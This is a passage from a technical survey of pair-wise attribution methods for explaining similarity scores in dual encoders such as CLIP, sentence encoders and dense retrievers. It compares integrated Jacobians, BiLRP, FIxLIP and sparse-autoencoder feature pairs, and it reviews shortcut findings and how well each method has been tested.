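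FIxLIP performed best on 1,000 COCO pairs, while integrated Jacobians failed to order the sets correctly. A related test used randomly masked inputs to compare the similarity each explanation predicted with CLIP's actual similarity. The rank correlation was only about 0.5 for the methods other than FIxLIP.

Integrated Jacobians look excellent in one paper's tests but poor in some of another's. Baniecki and colleagues, who call the method XCLIP, think it fails in those tests because it covers only interactions between image and text. It has no terms for single features or for interactions within one input.

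The mixed difference provides a check on this explanation because it excludes the main effects of the visible image and the visible caption. Excluding the caption's main effect can change the ranking of patches only when words are removed too, because that effect stays constant while the caption is fixed.

A small dual encoder shows the effect. Let its embeddings be (a₁, a₂ + 2) and (b₁, b₂), so that

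f = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + 2b₂

The word b₂ raises the score whatever the picture contains. With all features equal to 1 and references at 0, integrated Jacobians correctly give 1 to each of the two matches. If the caption stays intact, removing either image region lowers the score by 1, as the pair scores predict. The predictions go wrong when parts of both inputs are missing:

| Visible features | Model's score | Sum of visible pair scores |
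|---|---|---|
| a₁ and b₁ | 1 | 1 |
| a₂ and b₂ | 3 | 1 |
| b₁ and b₂ | 2 | 0 |
| All four | 4 | 2 |

Missing main effects can therefore produce exactly the reported pattern, but it is less certain that they do so in CLIP. The caption's main effect is the more likely cause, because integrated Jacobians ranked patches well when the caption was fixed, even though the image's main effect still matters in that case. The results for words fit this explanation, since integrated Jacobians had little or no advantage on words over InteractionLIME, whose pair weights absorb main effects. But InteractionLIME's samples also cover words better than patches, which could explain the same result.

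Interactions within one input are a weaker explanation for the conflict. They make integrated Jacobians underestimate the effect of deleting "hot" in the "hot dog" example, but that error would appear whether or not the image stayed intact. It therefore can't by itself explain why the method does well in one kind of test and badly in the other. It could still make the joint test harder, because that test has many more combinations to get wrong.

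Baniecki and colleagues tested the published implementation, which lacks the main effects. A program can compute these from the integrated Jacobians, and adding them makes all four rows of the table correct. Testing the extended version on CLIP would help to explain the failure there. If it still failed, the remaining possible causes would be interactions within one input and the choice of reference, which differs between the method and the test.

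The multi-object game avoids the problem because it counts only word-patch pairs. Its result is reasonable to rely on for finding which word goes with which region. The joint test matters more for predicting the similarity of shortened captions and cropped images.

### Weaknesses of the tests

Most of these tests rely on masked inputs, so the similarity may fall because the masked photograph looks strange rather than because the missing patches mattered. Moeller and colleagues therefore also tested natural captions in which they replaced the word for one object with the word for another that could plausibly have been there. In 100 hand-annotated COCO pairs, the similarity fell 95.2% of the time, and so did the attribution between the changed word and the object's box. With captions built from a template, the similarity fell in 89.1% of cases and the attribution in 74.1%. The figures are encouraging,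 but Moeller and colleagues report them only for their own method, so the results don't help to rank the alternatives.

Bounding boxes have a different weakness. They record where people see an object, while CLIP may recognise a tennis racket partly by the court around it. A method that correctly reports the court's influence then loses points. The scores also depend on the model as well as the method, so a low score can reflect a poor model even when the explanation is accurate. When Moeller and colleagues fine-tuned a LAION-trained CLIP on COCO, the accuracy of the same attribution method in the point game rose from 63.3% to 83.2%. Baniecki and colleagues use their game to compare models as well, and FIxLIP scores .81 on two objects with CLIP but .90 with SigLIP-2.

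Human gaze, which Shankar and colleagues predict with integrated Jacobians, could replace the boxes, but it would test what happens inside CLIP no more directly, because gaze data also come from people.

Another reason for caution is that the researchers mostly tested their own methods. BiLRP did best in its developers' papers, integrated Jacobians did best in most of their developers' tests, and FIxLIP did best in the masked-input tests its developers designed. FIxLIP also had an advantage in the random-mask test because it fits its scores to the same kind of masked inputs. The papers also differed in which methods they compared. Baniecki and colleagues left out InteractionLIME because they found no public code, and Interaction-CAM because they did not know how to extend it from pairs of images to text.

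Results that go against the researchers' own interests deserve more weight. Baniecki and colleagues report that integrated Jacobians beat their own method, FIxLIP, when there are two or more objects, and Moeller and colleagues report that InteractionLIME does better than their own method, integrated Jacobians, on words.

Baniecki and colleagues also used the 1,000 COCO pairs that their CLIP models scored as most similar. Their results may not apply to pairs with lower scores, such as a query and a relevant document that a search engine ranked too low.

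### Why completeness does not guarantee a useful score

Better tests would not remove every doubt, because users cannot reliably answer some questions from an attribution. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies what users can infer from a first-order attribution about the model's behaviour near an input, such as whether raising a feature a little would raise the output.

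The main theorem concerns methods that satisfy completeness and linearity. Linearity requires that when a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a common method based on Shapley values, have both properties. The theorem also assumes that the reference lies outside the neighbourhood in question and that the possible models include enough piecewise linear functions, a condition that ReLU networks of moderate size meet.

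Under these conditions, no rule for inferring a model's behaviour from its attribution is guaranteed to beat random guessing. If a rule correctly detects one kind of behaviour in at least a fraction s of cases for every model that has it, then it also wrongly reports that behaviour in at least a fraction s of cases for some model with the opposite behaviour. The proof constructs a model for any combination of attribution and local behaviour.

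Two models each take a single feature, x, with a reference value of 0 and an input value of 1. The first model outputs x. The second model's output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1.5 at x = 0.75, then falls to 1 at x = 1 and keeps falling. Integrated gradients gives x a score of 1 in both models, because both outputs change from 0 to 1 between the reference and the input. But increasing x slightly from 1 raises the first model's output and lowers the second's.

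The theorem covers scores for single features, but the example also applies to pairs. With each model in turn as the encoder g, and with h(b) = b and b = 1, Integrated Jacobians give the pair a score of 1, even though increasing a strengthens the match in one model and weakens it in the other. Hessian × Product distinguishes the models because it uses the slope at the input. It gives scores of 1 and −2, but −2 poorly explains a similarity of 1.

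A worst-case theorem might not matter for the networks people train, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on eight datasets of tables and images. For each dataset, they trained ten networks and changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. They tested whether attributions could predict the direction in which the output changed, and whether it was sensitive to the feature at all. Integrated gradients and SHAP came close to random guessing on both tests. Simpler local methods, such as the plain gradient, sometimes did better on tables, but no method did much better than chance on images.

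They advise stating the question precisely and then querying the model many times. This is unusually easy with dual encoders, which encode the image and caption separately. For example, a user may want the joint effect of removing one word and one patch from an otherwise complete input. For a caption of 10 words and an image of 196 patches, the program encodes the full image, 196 versions with one patch missing, the full caption, and 10 versions with one word missing. These 208 encodings give the exact mixed difference for all 1,960 pairs. However, removing one patch at a time can miss the effect of a dog that covers many patches, because the dog may still be recognisable when any one of them is removed. FIxLIP's random masks address this by removing many patches at once.

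*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that linear feature attributions fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and that attributions to groups of features can succeed. Pair scores are a step toward group attributions, though "hot", "dog" and the sausage would need a group of three.

Opitz and colleagues accept in their primer that no method is certain to be faithful to the model. They suggest treating attributions as "independent pieces of evidence" about a phenomenon instead of looking for the one true explanation. In their example, attributions from integrated Jacobians support the claim that text-similarity models give too little weight to negation. So does an experiment in which retrieval models ranked documents that differed only by a negation, and most did no better than a random ranking.

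This is a sensible reply, provided the evidence is independent. Integrated Jacobians, BiLRP and Hessian × Product share the same structure, and all three miss interactions within an input. If they agree, they may share an error. A behavioural experiment like the one on negation is a much better check because it doesn't rely on attributions.

### BiLRP and integrated Jacobians

None of the experiments above compares BiLRP directly with integrated Jacobians. Vasileiou and Eberle compared BiLRP with Hessian × Product and token embeddings. Moeller et al. and Baniecki et al. tested integrated Jacobians but not BiLRP. The primer by Opitz et al. discusses both methods without comparing them experimentally.

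BiLRP beat Hessian × Product at matching nouns, and integrated Jacobians beat Interaction-CAM, a version of Hessian × Product, at locating objects. These results can't be used to rank BiLRP against integrated Jacobians, because the tasks, models and layers were all different. The noun-matching task would suit a direct comparison, since its answers are known and both methods work on BERT.

Until there is such a comparison, the choice of method has to depend mainly on what each one requires and what it leaves out. In the table, K is the number of embedding components, often 768, and N is the number of points on the integration path.

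| Method | Needs | Cost for one pair of inputs | Guarantees | Omits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order map with one input fixed | Gradients or masked inputs | From one backward pass upwards | With integrated gradients or Shapley values, the total equals the change in score from the reference | Which features matched |
| Hessian × Product | First derivatives | 2K backward passes | Exact total for bias-free ReLU encoders with a dot product | Main effects, within-input interactions, behaviour away from the input |
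| Integrated Hessians | Second derivatives and a reference | Second derivatives at about 50 to 300 points | Total equals the change in score from the reference | Part of each pure interaction, which it gives to single features |
| Shapley–Taylor index | Scores of masked inputs | All subsets, or a large sample of orderings | Exact total; a pure interaction of two features goes entirely to the pair | Separate scores for interactions of three or more features |
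| Integrated Jacobians | First derivatives, separate encoders and two references | 2KN backward passes, with N at least 50 in most uses | Total approaches the mixed difference as N grows | Main effects and within-input interactions |
| BiLRP | A propagation rule for every type of layer | 2K modified backward passes; about two minutes for two sentences on a 12 GB GPU | Exact total for bias-free ReLU encoders with a dot product | Contributions of biases, within-input interactions and, in its transformer version, changes in attention weights |
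| FIxLIP | Scores of masked inputs and a value for p | About 7,400 encodings in a typical case, plus a regression | With enough masks, the best fit that uses single features and pairs | Separate scores for interactions of three or more features; an exact total |
| InteractionLIME | Scores of masked inputs | About 1,000 masked pairs, plus fitting | No exact total | Separate main effects and within-input interactions |
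| Products of token or patch embeddings | The encoders' final vectors | One run of each encoder | Exact total only if the model averages these vectors into its embedding and uses a dot product | How the network produced the vectors |

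## What pair attributions have shown about real models

Researchers have often used pair scores to look for models that give the right answer for the wrong reason. They call this a Clever Hans effect, after a horse that people believed could do arithmetic. *Challenges and Prospects in Vision and Language Research* explains that Hans was responding to tiny signals from his handler and audience. A similarity model does something similar if it rates two photographs of the same athlete as alike because of a flag in the background. Pair scores can suggest such a shortcut, but confirming it requires a test that doesn't rely on attributions, such as removing the flag and computing the similarity again.

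### Shortcuts in image similarity

The flag comes from a test in which Eberle and colleagues checked whether VGG-16's similarity scores stay high when people in a scene move. Using sports videos, they divided the average similarity of nearby frames from the same video by the average similarity of all pairs of frames. The ratio rose from 2.30 at layer 5 to 4.00 at layer 31, which suggests that movement affects the scores least at the deepest layer.

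In a video of a diver, BiLRP's pair scores linked parts of her rotating body across the frames, which suggests that the model followed her movement. But when a footballer took a corner kick, a sizable part of the similarity came from the corner flag, which stood still. In a golf video, some of it came from a small red object in the grass. Objects like these raise the similarity between frames even if the model can't follow the athlete. VGG-16 also gave high similarity scores to two pairs of historical illustrations that differed by a rotation, mainly because it matched fixed elements at the centre or the border.

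These are selected examples, and Eberle and colleagues did not remove the flag or the red object and measure the ratio again. The examples give good reason to distrust the ratio, but they do not show how much the shortcuts inflate it. A first-order map of a single frame might also have highlighted the flag. Pair scores are more useful when the match is unexpected, as when VGG-16 matched a horse's muzzle to a sheep's head in another of their examples.

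Kauffmann and colleagues found a more worrying shortcut in PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on radiology images and their captions. They used its image embeddings to train a classifier that detects COVID-19 in chest X-rays. All the positive X-rays and some of the negative ones came from a collection on GitHub. Most of the negative ones came from an older collection at the US National Institutes of Health. The classifier was 88.6% accurate, averaged over the two classes. But for two pairs of COVID-positive X-rays, BiLRP traced the similarity to text-like annotations on both images in each pair.

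Splitting the test results by collection confirmed, independently of BiLRP, that the classifier is unreliable. It got every NIH image right but wrongly flagged 40% of the negative GitHub images as COVID-19, although that was only 10 of 25 X-rays. A model that relied on annotations would make this kind of error, but so might one that relied on other differences between the collections.

The evidence is much stronger for ordinary photographs. Kauffmann and colleagues compared CLIP with SimCLR and Barlow Twins, two image encoders trained without labels to match altered versions of the same picture. In two photographs of garbage trucks, CLIP matched a logo in the lower left corner, while SimCLR and Barlow Twins matched the trucks. In photographs of fish, all three responded to the people in the pictures rather than the fish.

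They then trained a simple classifier on each encoder's embeddings and tested it under conditions where the shortcut no longer helped. For trucks, they added a logo to every image. For fish, they kept only the images with people and rebalanced the classes. The table gives the accuracy in percent and includes an encoder trained with labels for comparison:

| Encoder | Trucks | Trucks, logo on every image | Fish | Fish, only images with people |
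|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 |
| Trained with labels | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 |

Adding the logo lowered CLIP's accuracy by 4.5 points and barely changed that of the other encoders, as the pair scores had suggested. Kauffmann and colleagues also removed the feature maps in an early layer of CLIP that responded most to text. CLIP's accuracy then rose to 85.0% on the images with logos and stayed almost the same on the original images. Because these experiments changed the input and the model directly, together they confirm that CLIP relied on printed text.

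The fish results are harder to interpret because photographs with people in them may be more difficult for any encoder. Even the one trained with labels lost 2 points. SimCLR and Barlow Twins lost more, which still fits the BiLRP finding. Kauffmann and colleagues suggest that the cause is cropping during training, since a person in the centre of a photograph often appears in both crops and the encoder can match them by the person alone.

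CLIP's sensitivity to printed text may also explain an odd match that Baniecki and colleagues found with FIxLIP. For a photograph of something suspended between two parking meters, the strongest interaction was between the caption token "doll" and an image patch containing the printed word "dollar". Two separate first-order maps could have highlighted the token and the patch, but would not have shown that the model had matched them with each other.

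The "dollar" case is a single example, and Baniecki and colleagues did not test it further. A test would need only four similarity scores, one for each combination of caption (with or without "doll") and image (printed word visible or covered). If the match is real, covering the printed word should lower the similarity more when "doll" is in the caption.

In another FIxLIP example, the most important text token was "ant", the second half of "hydrant". A first-order score for "ant" alone could mislead a reader into thinking of the insect. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* shows how the two halves of the word interact in MetaCLIP-2, a related model, by measuring how one token changes the attribution of another.

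### Choosing a layer and checking a model of historical tables

Eberle and colleagues also used BiLRP to predict which layer of VGG-16 would work best on new tasks. They took two collections of face photographs and one of illustrations from early astronomy textbooks. For each collection, they explained the similarity between one test image and its closest match in the training data. The scores concentrated on a few features, such as the eyes or nose, at layer 31 but covered much more of the image at layer 17. Eberle and colleagues suspected that the top layers had become too specialised in VGG-16's original task and had lost details needed to tell faces apart.

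To check this, they trained linear classifiers on the activations of five layers. The table gives the share of test images that each classifier got right:

| Collection | Classes | Layer 5 | Layer 10 | Layer 17 | Layer 24 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained Facial Images | 605 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.19 |
| Labeled Faces in the Wild | 61 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
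| Astronomy illustrations | 111 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

Layer 17 was best in every case. The classifiers don't use BiLRP, so their results independently confirm that the middle layers transfer better. The size of the drop in accuracy is harder to predict from the explanations. For the illustrations, BiLRP also showed a narrow set of matches at layer 31, but accuracy there fell by only 0.02.

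Explanations are especially attractive when labels are scarce, as they are for the numerical tables in the same astronomy textbooks. Eberle and colleagues built a network that detects single digits, combines neighbouring digits into pairs such as 25, and counts how often each of the 100 possible pairs occurs on a page. The similarity of two pages is the dot product of their counts.

Eberle and colleagues checked their network on two tables that they already knew had the same content. BiLRP showed that the network matched the right digits, even when they were in different places on the page. VGG-16 failed to distinguish between different pairs of digits, and some of its similarity came from the table borders. From this one comparison, they concluded that their network was clearly better for the task.

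A later, larger study supports this conclusion, which was based on only one pair of tables. *Insightful analysis of historical sources at scales beyond human capabilities* (Eberle, Büttner and colleagues, 2023) applied the approach to 359 textbook editions printed between 1472 and 1650, with tables on about 10,000 of their 76,000 pages. The digit-pair counts correlated with hand-annotated pages at an average of 0.84 where there were few digits and 0.93 where there were many. They were also better than VGG-16's embeddings at finding copies of the same table. These tests use human annotations instead of attributions, so they independently confirm that the network captures the contents of the tables.

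The historical findings came from grouping similar tables, and Eberle and colleagues used BiLRP to check the similarity scores. One finding was that the variety of number-heavy tables in print fell sharply between 1540 and 1560. The fall disappeared when they excluded a group of tables that came from editions of Oronce Finé's works. Finé, the French royal mathematician, published and republished his works in quick succession around 1550.

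### What sentence encoders match

In the sentence encoder S-MPNet, 38% of the token-pair scores at layer 11 are negative, so mismatches count against matches in its similarity scores. To find how many token pairs it takes to account for one similarity score, Möller and colleagues also sorted the token pairs by the absolute size of their scores and added them up, across 1,000 pairs of test sentences.

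The top 5% of token pairs added up to 77% of the similarity on average, but the standard deviation was 133 percentage points, so a few matches don't reliably account for the result. The top scores might add up to double the similarity for one pair of sentences and to a negative number for another. Bringing the standard deviation below 5% required at least 78% of the token pairs. For two 20-token sentences, that is 312 of the 400 pairs, compared with 20 in the top 5%.

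A diagram that shows only the strongest links can therefore mislead readers about why a score is high or low. This result describes how the attributions add up, and Möller and colleagues did not confirm it by changing the sentences. Deleting words would test it only indirectly, because deleting a word removes every pair that includes it.

Möller and colleagues found that nouns and verbs were prominent among the highest-scoring pairs. Vasileiou and Eberle found much the same with BiLRP when they added up the scores for each combination of word types in 1,379 sentence pairs. In Sentence-BERT, the combinations with the most weight were noun with noun, noun with verb, and noun with separator token (a marker that BERT adds to the text). In plain BERT with averaged token vectors, the strongest combination was two separator tokens. Such a match gives no information about what the sentences mean,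 which may partly explain why plain BERT agrees much less with human ratings than Sentence-BERT does.

The agreement between the two groups is encouraging, but both analyses favour common types of words, so nouns could lead the totals partly because sentences contain so many of them. Neither analysis includes an independent test, such as deleting equal numbers of nouns, verbs and other words and comparing the effects on the similarity.

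Vasileiou and Eberle studied 100 pairs of biomedical sentences that five experts had rated for similarity, and found that many of the strongest matches were between identical words. For the quarter of pairs that the models scored as most similar, Sentence-BERT and BERT relied mainly on matches such as "leukemia" with "leukemia" and "cancer" with "cancers". This works when the sentences mean the same thing, but fails when they share vocabulary and report different findings.

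The models' errors fit this account, since their predictions were least accurate for sentences the experts rated as dissimilar. The ratings are independent of BiLRP, but they confirm only that the models do badly on these sentences. Showing that word matching is the cause would require changing a sentence's meaning while keeping most of its words.

Results across languages have the same limitation. Multilingual BERT's similarity scores correlated much less with human ratings when the two sentences were in different languages. BiLRP showed that matches between nouns and between verbs contributed less to the scores of English–German pairs than to those of English–English pairs. The lower correlation confirms that the model compares sentences less well across languages, but it doesn't show that the smaller contribution from noun and verb matches is the reason.

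Matching words is not enough to handle negation, and Vasileiou and Eberle say negation may require a more complex strategy. The attribution results are mixed. In one example from Möller and colleagues, S-MPNet correctly related "not" and "good" in one sentence to "bad" in the other. The attributions for the "poorly" example were also correct, except at the output layer. The retrieval experiment that Opitz and colleagues cite is independent evidence of a weakness with negation, but only in the retrieval models it tested.

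### How CLIP tells objects apart

Moeller and colleagues used integrated Jacobians to test whether CLIP only matches the right objects or also penalises wrong combinations. They chose COCO photographs with at least two kinds of object, such as a dog and a frisbee, and only one of each. They compared each word's score with its own object to its score with the other object.

The score for the matching object was positive in 97.1% of cases, while the score for the other object was negative in 65.6%. Fine-tuning on COCO raised the second figure to 70.1%. A first-order map for the whole caption could not have shown both scores, because it gives each region only one number.

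The altered captions from the previous section provide a partial check. The wrong word lowered the similarity itself, not just the attribution, in 95.2% of the hand-annotated COCO pairs, which is independent evidence that CLIP scores captions higher with the right word. But a negative pair score means that the wrong word lowers the similarity compared with having no word there, and testing that would require a third caption with the word removed.

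About a third of the scores for the other object were not negative. Moeller and colleagues often saw positive scores between mismatched objects in scenes such as kitchens, bathrooms and tennis courts, where certain objects usually appear together. They suspect that CLIP's training does too little to make it distinguish such objects, and suggest adding training examples that target these combinations.

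CLIP's ability to locate objects also varied greatly from one class to another. In a version trained on the LAION dataset, an average of 92% of the positive attribution for "sheep" fell inside the sheep's box, compared with only 7% for "snowboard". The figures for phones and baseball bats were almost as low. Object size may explain part of this gap, since even if attribution were spread evenly over the picture, more of it would fall inside a large box than a small one.

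When Moeller and colleagues fine-tuned the model on captioned COCO photographs, the median share of attribution inside the boxes rose from 49.4% to 71.1%, even though the training did not use the boxes. For OpenAI's original model, it rose from 72.3% to 78.0%. Size cannot explain these improvements. In one example, the LAION model missed a clock before fine-tuning but found it afterwards. Moeller and colleagues conclude that CLIP needs direct exposure to some kinds of object before it can link the word to the image. This is plausible, but the evidence still depends on attributions, even though people drew the boxes. An independent test could check whether fine-tuning also makes the model better at choosing between captions that name different objects.

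In Baniecki and colleagues' game with several objects, SigLIP-2 still scored higher than CLIP when the models divided the picture into more patches (0.88 against 0.81 with two objects), though a bigger version of SigLIP-2 scored only 0.85. Baniecki and colleagues conclude that some models are easier to explain faithfully with pairs, but SigLIP-2 might instead have scored higher because it is better at distinguishing the objects.

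Moeller and colleagues also sorted the worst cases by hand. These were image–caption pairs in which less than 20% of the positive attribution fell inside the right box, and there were about 200 for each of three models. About half involved scenes with strongly associated objects, such as baseball fields, bathrooms and offices. The rest included partly hidden objects, unusual scenes, attributions that extended past the edge of a box, and objects that the model had misidentified.

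Some of these may not be failures of the model, since CLIP may use an object's surroundings to recognise it. Moeller and colleagues did not test this independently, but one could easily do so by comparing CLIP's scores for "baseball bat" on photographs of a bat without a field and of a field without a bat.

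## Pairs of learned features instead of pairs of tokens

A table of token pairs can show that a model matched "fall" in a query with "fall" in a passage, but not whether the match reflects the sense of a season or a drop. In an example from *Decoding Dense Embeddings* (Park, Kim and Ko, 2025), the query was "when does the fall start", and keyword search favoured a passage about the speed of falling objects. The paper's own method found a passage about the season, and one of the features it matched on was described as "Solstices and equinoxes define seasonal cycles". Such features are directions in the embedding space that a separate program learns from many texts. Writing both embeddings in terms of these features gives a table whose rows and columns are concepts instead of words.

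### Multiplying out the features

Write the two embeddings as

u = Σᵢ xᵢ dᵢ + e_u

v = Σⱼ yⱼ d′ⱼ + e_v

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, xᵢ is its activation (how strongly it is present in the first input), and e_u is whatever the features miss. The second line does the same for the other input. The dot product becomes

uᵀv = Σᵢⱼ xᵢ yⱼ dᵢᵀd′ⱼ + terms that contain e_u or e_v

This is the same bilinear model, with features in place of words and dᵢᵀd′ⱼ as the weights. Computing the pair scores therefore requires no gradients, integration path or reference input.

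Suppose there are only two features, one for villains and one for fantasy, for the question "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?" and the passage about Sauron. Their directions are the same for both inputs, d₁ = (1, 0, 0) and d₂ = (0.6, 0.8, 0), with a cosine of 0.6. The question has activations of 2 and 1 and an error of (0, 0, 0.5). The passage has activations of 1 and 2 and an error of (0, 0, 1). The embeddings are (2.6, 0.8, 0.5) and (2.2, 1.6, 1), and their dot product is 7.5.

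| | Passage: villains | Passage: fantasy |
|---|---|---|
| Question: villains | 2 × 1 × 1 = 2 | 2 × 2 × 0.6 = 2.4 |
| Question: fantasy | 1 × 1 × 0.6 = 0.6 | 1 × 2 × 1 = 2 |

The four cells add up to 7, and the product of the two errors supplies the other 0.5. (If the errors were not at right angles to the features, the sum would also include terms that pair a feature with an error.) The largest cell pairs two different features. Their directions overlap, so a passage about fantasy gains points on a question about villains. An explanation that listed only the features the two texts share would account for 4 of the 7.5 points.

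Some feature directions must overlap when there are more features than dimensions. With 24,576 features in 768 dimensions, the root-mean-square cosine between different directions is at least 0.036. That is small, but if each text activates 32 features, at least 992 of the 1,024 pairs combine different features, and their contributions can add up. *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measures overlap as the average absolute cosine between all pairs of directions. That average could understate the problem if features that occur in the same texts overlap more than most.

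Whitening can avoid overlap by making the components of each embedding uncorrelated. Zhao and Li prove that whitening determines what each component stands for, up to order and sign, if the components differ in strength. Each component then pairs only with its counterpart. But this gives at most 768 concepts for a 768-dimensional embedding, and there can be far more learned features than that.

### How a program learns the features

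The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a network with one hidden layer much wider than the embedding. Its encoder computes an activation for every feature and keeps only the largest, often 32 to 128 of them. Its decoder multiplies each remaining activation by that feature's direction and adds up the results to rebuild the embedding. Training minimizes the difference between the rebuilt embedding and the original. Researchers then show a language model the texts that activate a feature most strongly and ask it to describe the feature briefly.

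A sparse autoencoder usually uses different directions to detect a feature and to rebuild it. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) reports an average cosine of about 0.8 between the two directions in autoencoders for the language model Gemma-2-9B, and a much lower average for Llama-3.1-8B. The pair scores above must be calculated with the rebuilding directions.

Most autoencoders also add a fixed vector to every rebuilt embedding. When two rebuilt embeddings are multiplied, the score therefore again has a constant, two main effects that each depend on only one input, and an interaction. When a search engine ranks documents for one query, the constant and the query's main effect are the same for every document, but the documents' main effects can change the order.

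### Explaining search results

Kang, Wang and Xiong (2024), in *Interpret and Control Dense Retrieval with Sparse Latent Features*, trained an autoencoder on embeddings of 8.8 million passages from the retriever BGE. They added a penalty for changing the relative scores of documents for a query. Park and colleagues trained theirs on the same passages and half a million queries, using the retriever SimLM. The table gives the mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant passage, for autoencoders with 128 active features:

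| Retriever | Original embeddings | Rebuilt embeddings | Ranking on features alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGE | 0.361 | 0.346 | 0.331 |
| SimLM | 0.411 | 0.371 | 0.368 |

The features keep most of the information that retrieval needs. Park and colleagues' autoencoder leaves 11% of the variance of the embeddings unexplained with 128 active features and 19% with 32. But each feature is clearer when fewer are active. A language model asked to find the one passage among ten that did not activate a given feature succeeded 86% of the time with 32 active features and 76% with 128.

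Park and colleagues therefore used the version with 32 features to test the descriptions on people. Annotators who were given the descriptions and activations for one passage picked that passage out of ten 94% of the time. They also predicted which of two passages SimLM would rank higher for a query, with 90% to 94% accuracy. The second result is harder to attribute to the features because the annotators also received the passages and may have judged them directly.

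Kang and colleagues changed the features to test the effect on the results. For the query "What is the primary focus of a university education?", boosting a feature for employment and salaries raised the number of job-related documents in the top five from two to three. In a larger test, they boosted, in each relevant document, the feature that the query activated most, and the mean reciprocal rank rose as high as 1.0. Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, object that this test used the relevant documents both to choose what to boost and to measure the gain. The test is good evidence that boosting features can move documents up the ranking, but not that a user could find the right feature without already knowing which documents are relevant.

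Feature descriptions are meant to remove ambiguity, but they can be ambiguous themselves. A passage about divorce lawyers' fees activated a feature that Kang and colleagues' program described as "tennis, courts, wimbledon, justices, decisions". If a query and a document matched on this feature, a reader would not know whether they had tennis courts or law courts in common.

Other descriptions are too vague to be useful, which is the problem that Cai, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Xetrieval*, set out to solve. For a question about Marx's theory of profit and a passage on wage labour, an ordinary autoencoder found shared features such as "Detailed explanations of concepts". Xetrieval found "Surplus value and capitalist profit". It works as follows:

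1. A language model writes a summary, a statement of purpose and a set of questions and answers for each training document.
2. Three small networks learn to predict the embeddings of these texts from the document's own embedding, so that later documents don't need the language model.
3. One autoencoder trains on the embeddings of queries, documents and generated texts.
4. The explanation lists every feature that is active in the query and in at least one of the document's four embeddings, its own and the three predicted ones.

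The surplus-value feature was active only in the predicted embeddings, although the retriever had scored the passage using its original embedding. To check that such features matter, Cai and colleagues removed the components along the listed directions from the original document embedding. The cosine similarity fell on all seven datasets, and fell further than when they removed the same number of the ordinary autoencoder's features. Keeping only the components along the listed directions raised the cosine similarity.

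This is evidence about the original score, but the comparison favours Xetrieval. To compare equal numbers of features, Cai and colleagues used all the features that the ordinary autoencoder found in both texts, but only the most strongly active ones from Xetrieval's list. The test also treats each set of features as a whole, so it gives no score for a single feature or pair. Another control could remove features that are active in the query but not in the document, since their directions may also point towards the query.

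Bouchacourt and Brison, who work at the medical company Doctolib, remove the off-diagonal and error terms by changing the retriever. They rank documents by the cosine between the lists of activations, without converting these back into embeddings. Only a feature's product with itself then counts. For the query "What is the impact of kidney stones on quality of life?", multiplying their published activations gives these contributions to the cosine:

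| Feature | Passage ranked 1st | Passage ranked 6th |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of life | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Kidney stones | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Kidney disease | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Pandemic impact | 0.03 | 0 |

The first passage answers the question, and the second is about a different disease. These four features make up about three quarters of each passage's cosine, and the "quality of life" feature accounts for most of the difference between the two cosines.

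The same analysis explained a ranking error. For a query about laboratory monitoring for newborns taking retinoids, the model ranked a passage about acne patients fourth and the passage with the answer 23rd. The acne passage did not activate the "infant health" feature, but its score gained more from "laboratory", "retinoids" and "surveillance" than the answer passage's did.

As with Möller and colleagues' adjusted sentence encoders, these contributions are exact for the new retriever, not for the BGE model it starts from. Bouchacourt and Brison trained their retriever with relevance labels for 1,400 medical queries. With 64 active features, it scored 57.1 on that benchmark by a standard ranking measure, compared with 53.1 for BGE. It did worse than BGE on two other collections of medical literature, scoring 31.9 to BGE's 38.2 on one and 68.8 to 77.2 on the other.

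Five medical experts used the descriptions to predict whether a feature would be active in a passage, and their averaged answers were right for 27 of 30 passages. But the features came from the 60 with the best automatic scores in a dictionary of 3,072. A language model's predictions for a broader sample correlated with the true activations at only 0.44 on the training collection and 0.23 to 0.33 on the others.

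### Query–key attributions inside a transformer

The same expansion applies to attention, because an attention score is a dot product too. Let r be the transformer's internal vector at the position that is looking for information, and s the vector at a position it might attend to. An attention head, one of many attention units that work in parallel, computes

(W_Q r)ᵀ(W_K s) = rᵀ W_QK s, where W_QK = W_QᵀW_K

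and divides by a constant. In Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, researchers at Anthropic replace r and s by sums of autoencoder features. The score becomes a sum of terms xᵢ yⱼ dᵢᵀW_QK dⱼ, plus terms for the autoencoder's fixed vector and its errors. They call these terms query–key attributions. Pairs of different features are now the main interest, because W_QK determines which features attract each other.

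In one of their cases, a text about visiting Aunt Sally stops after a second "Aunt", and Claude 3.5 Haiku continues it with "Sally". It was already clear that the model copied the name from its earlier position, but not why it attended there. The attributions showed that the relevant heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When Kamath and colleagues removed the aunt-and-uncle features from the key side of those heads, the model predicted generic aunt names instead.

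Kamath and colleagues also studied how a model answers whether a banana is yellow. Some heads attended to "banana" when the stated colour was right, and others when it was wrong. They found no clear evidence that the model works out the banana's colour and compares it with the stated one, as they had expected. Pairing the yellow and banana features raised the attention score in the first kind of head and lowered it in the second, while pairing red with banana had the opposite effects. Replacing a yellow feature with a red one on the query side of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". This intervention independently confirms the attribution, and many of the token-level findings about CLIP and sentence encoders still lack such a check.

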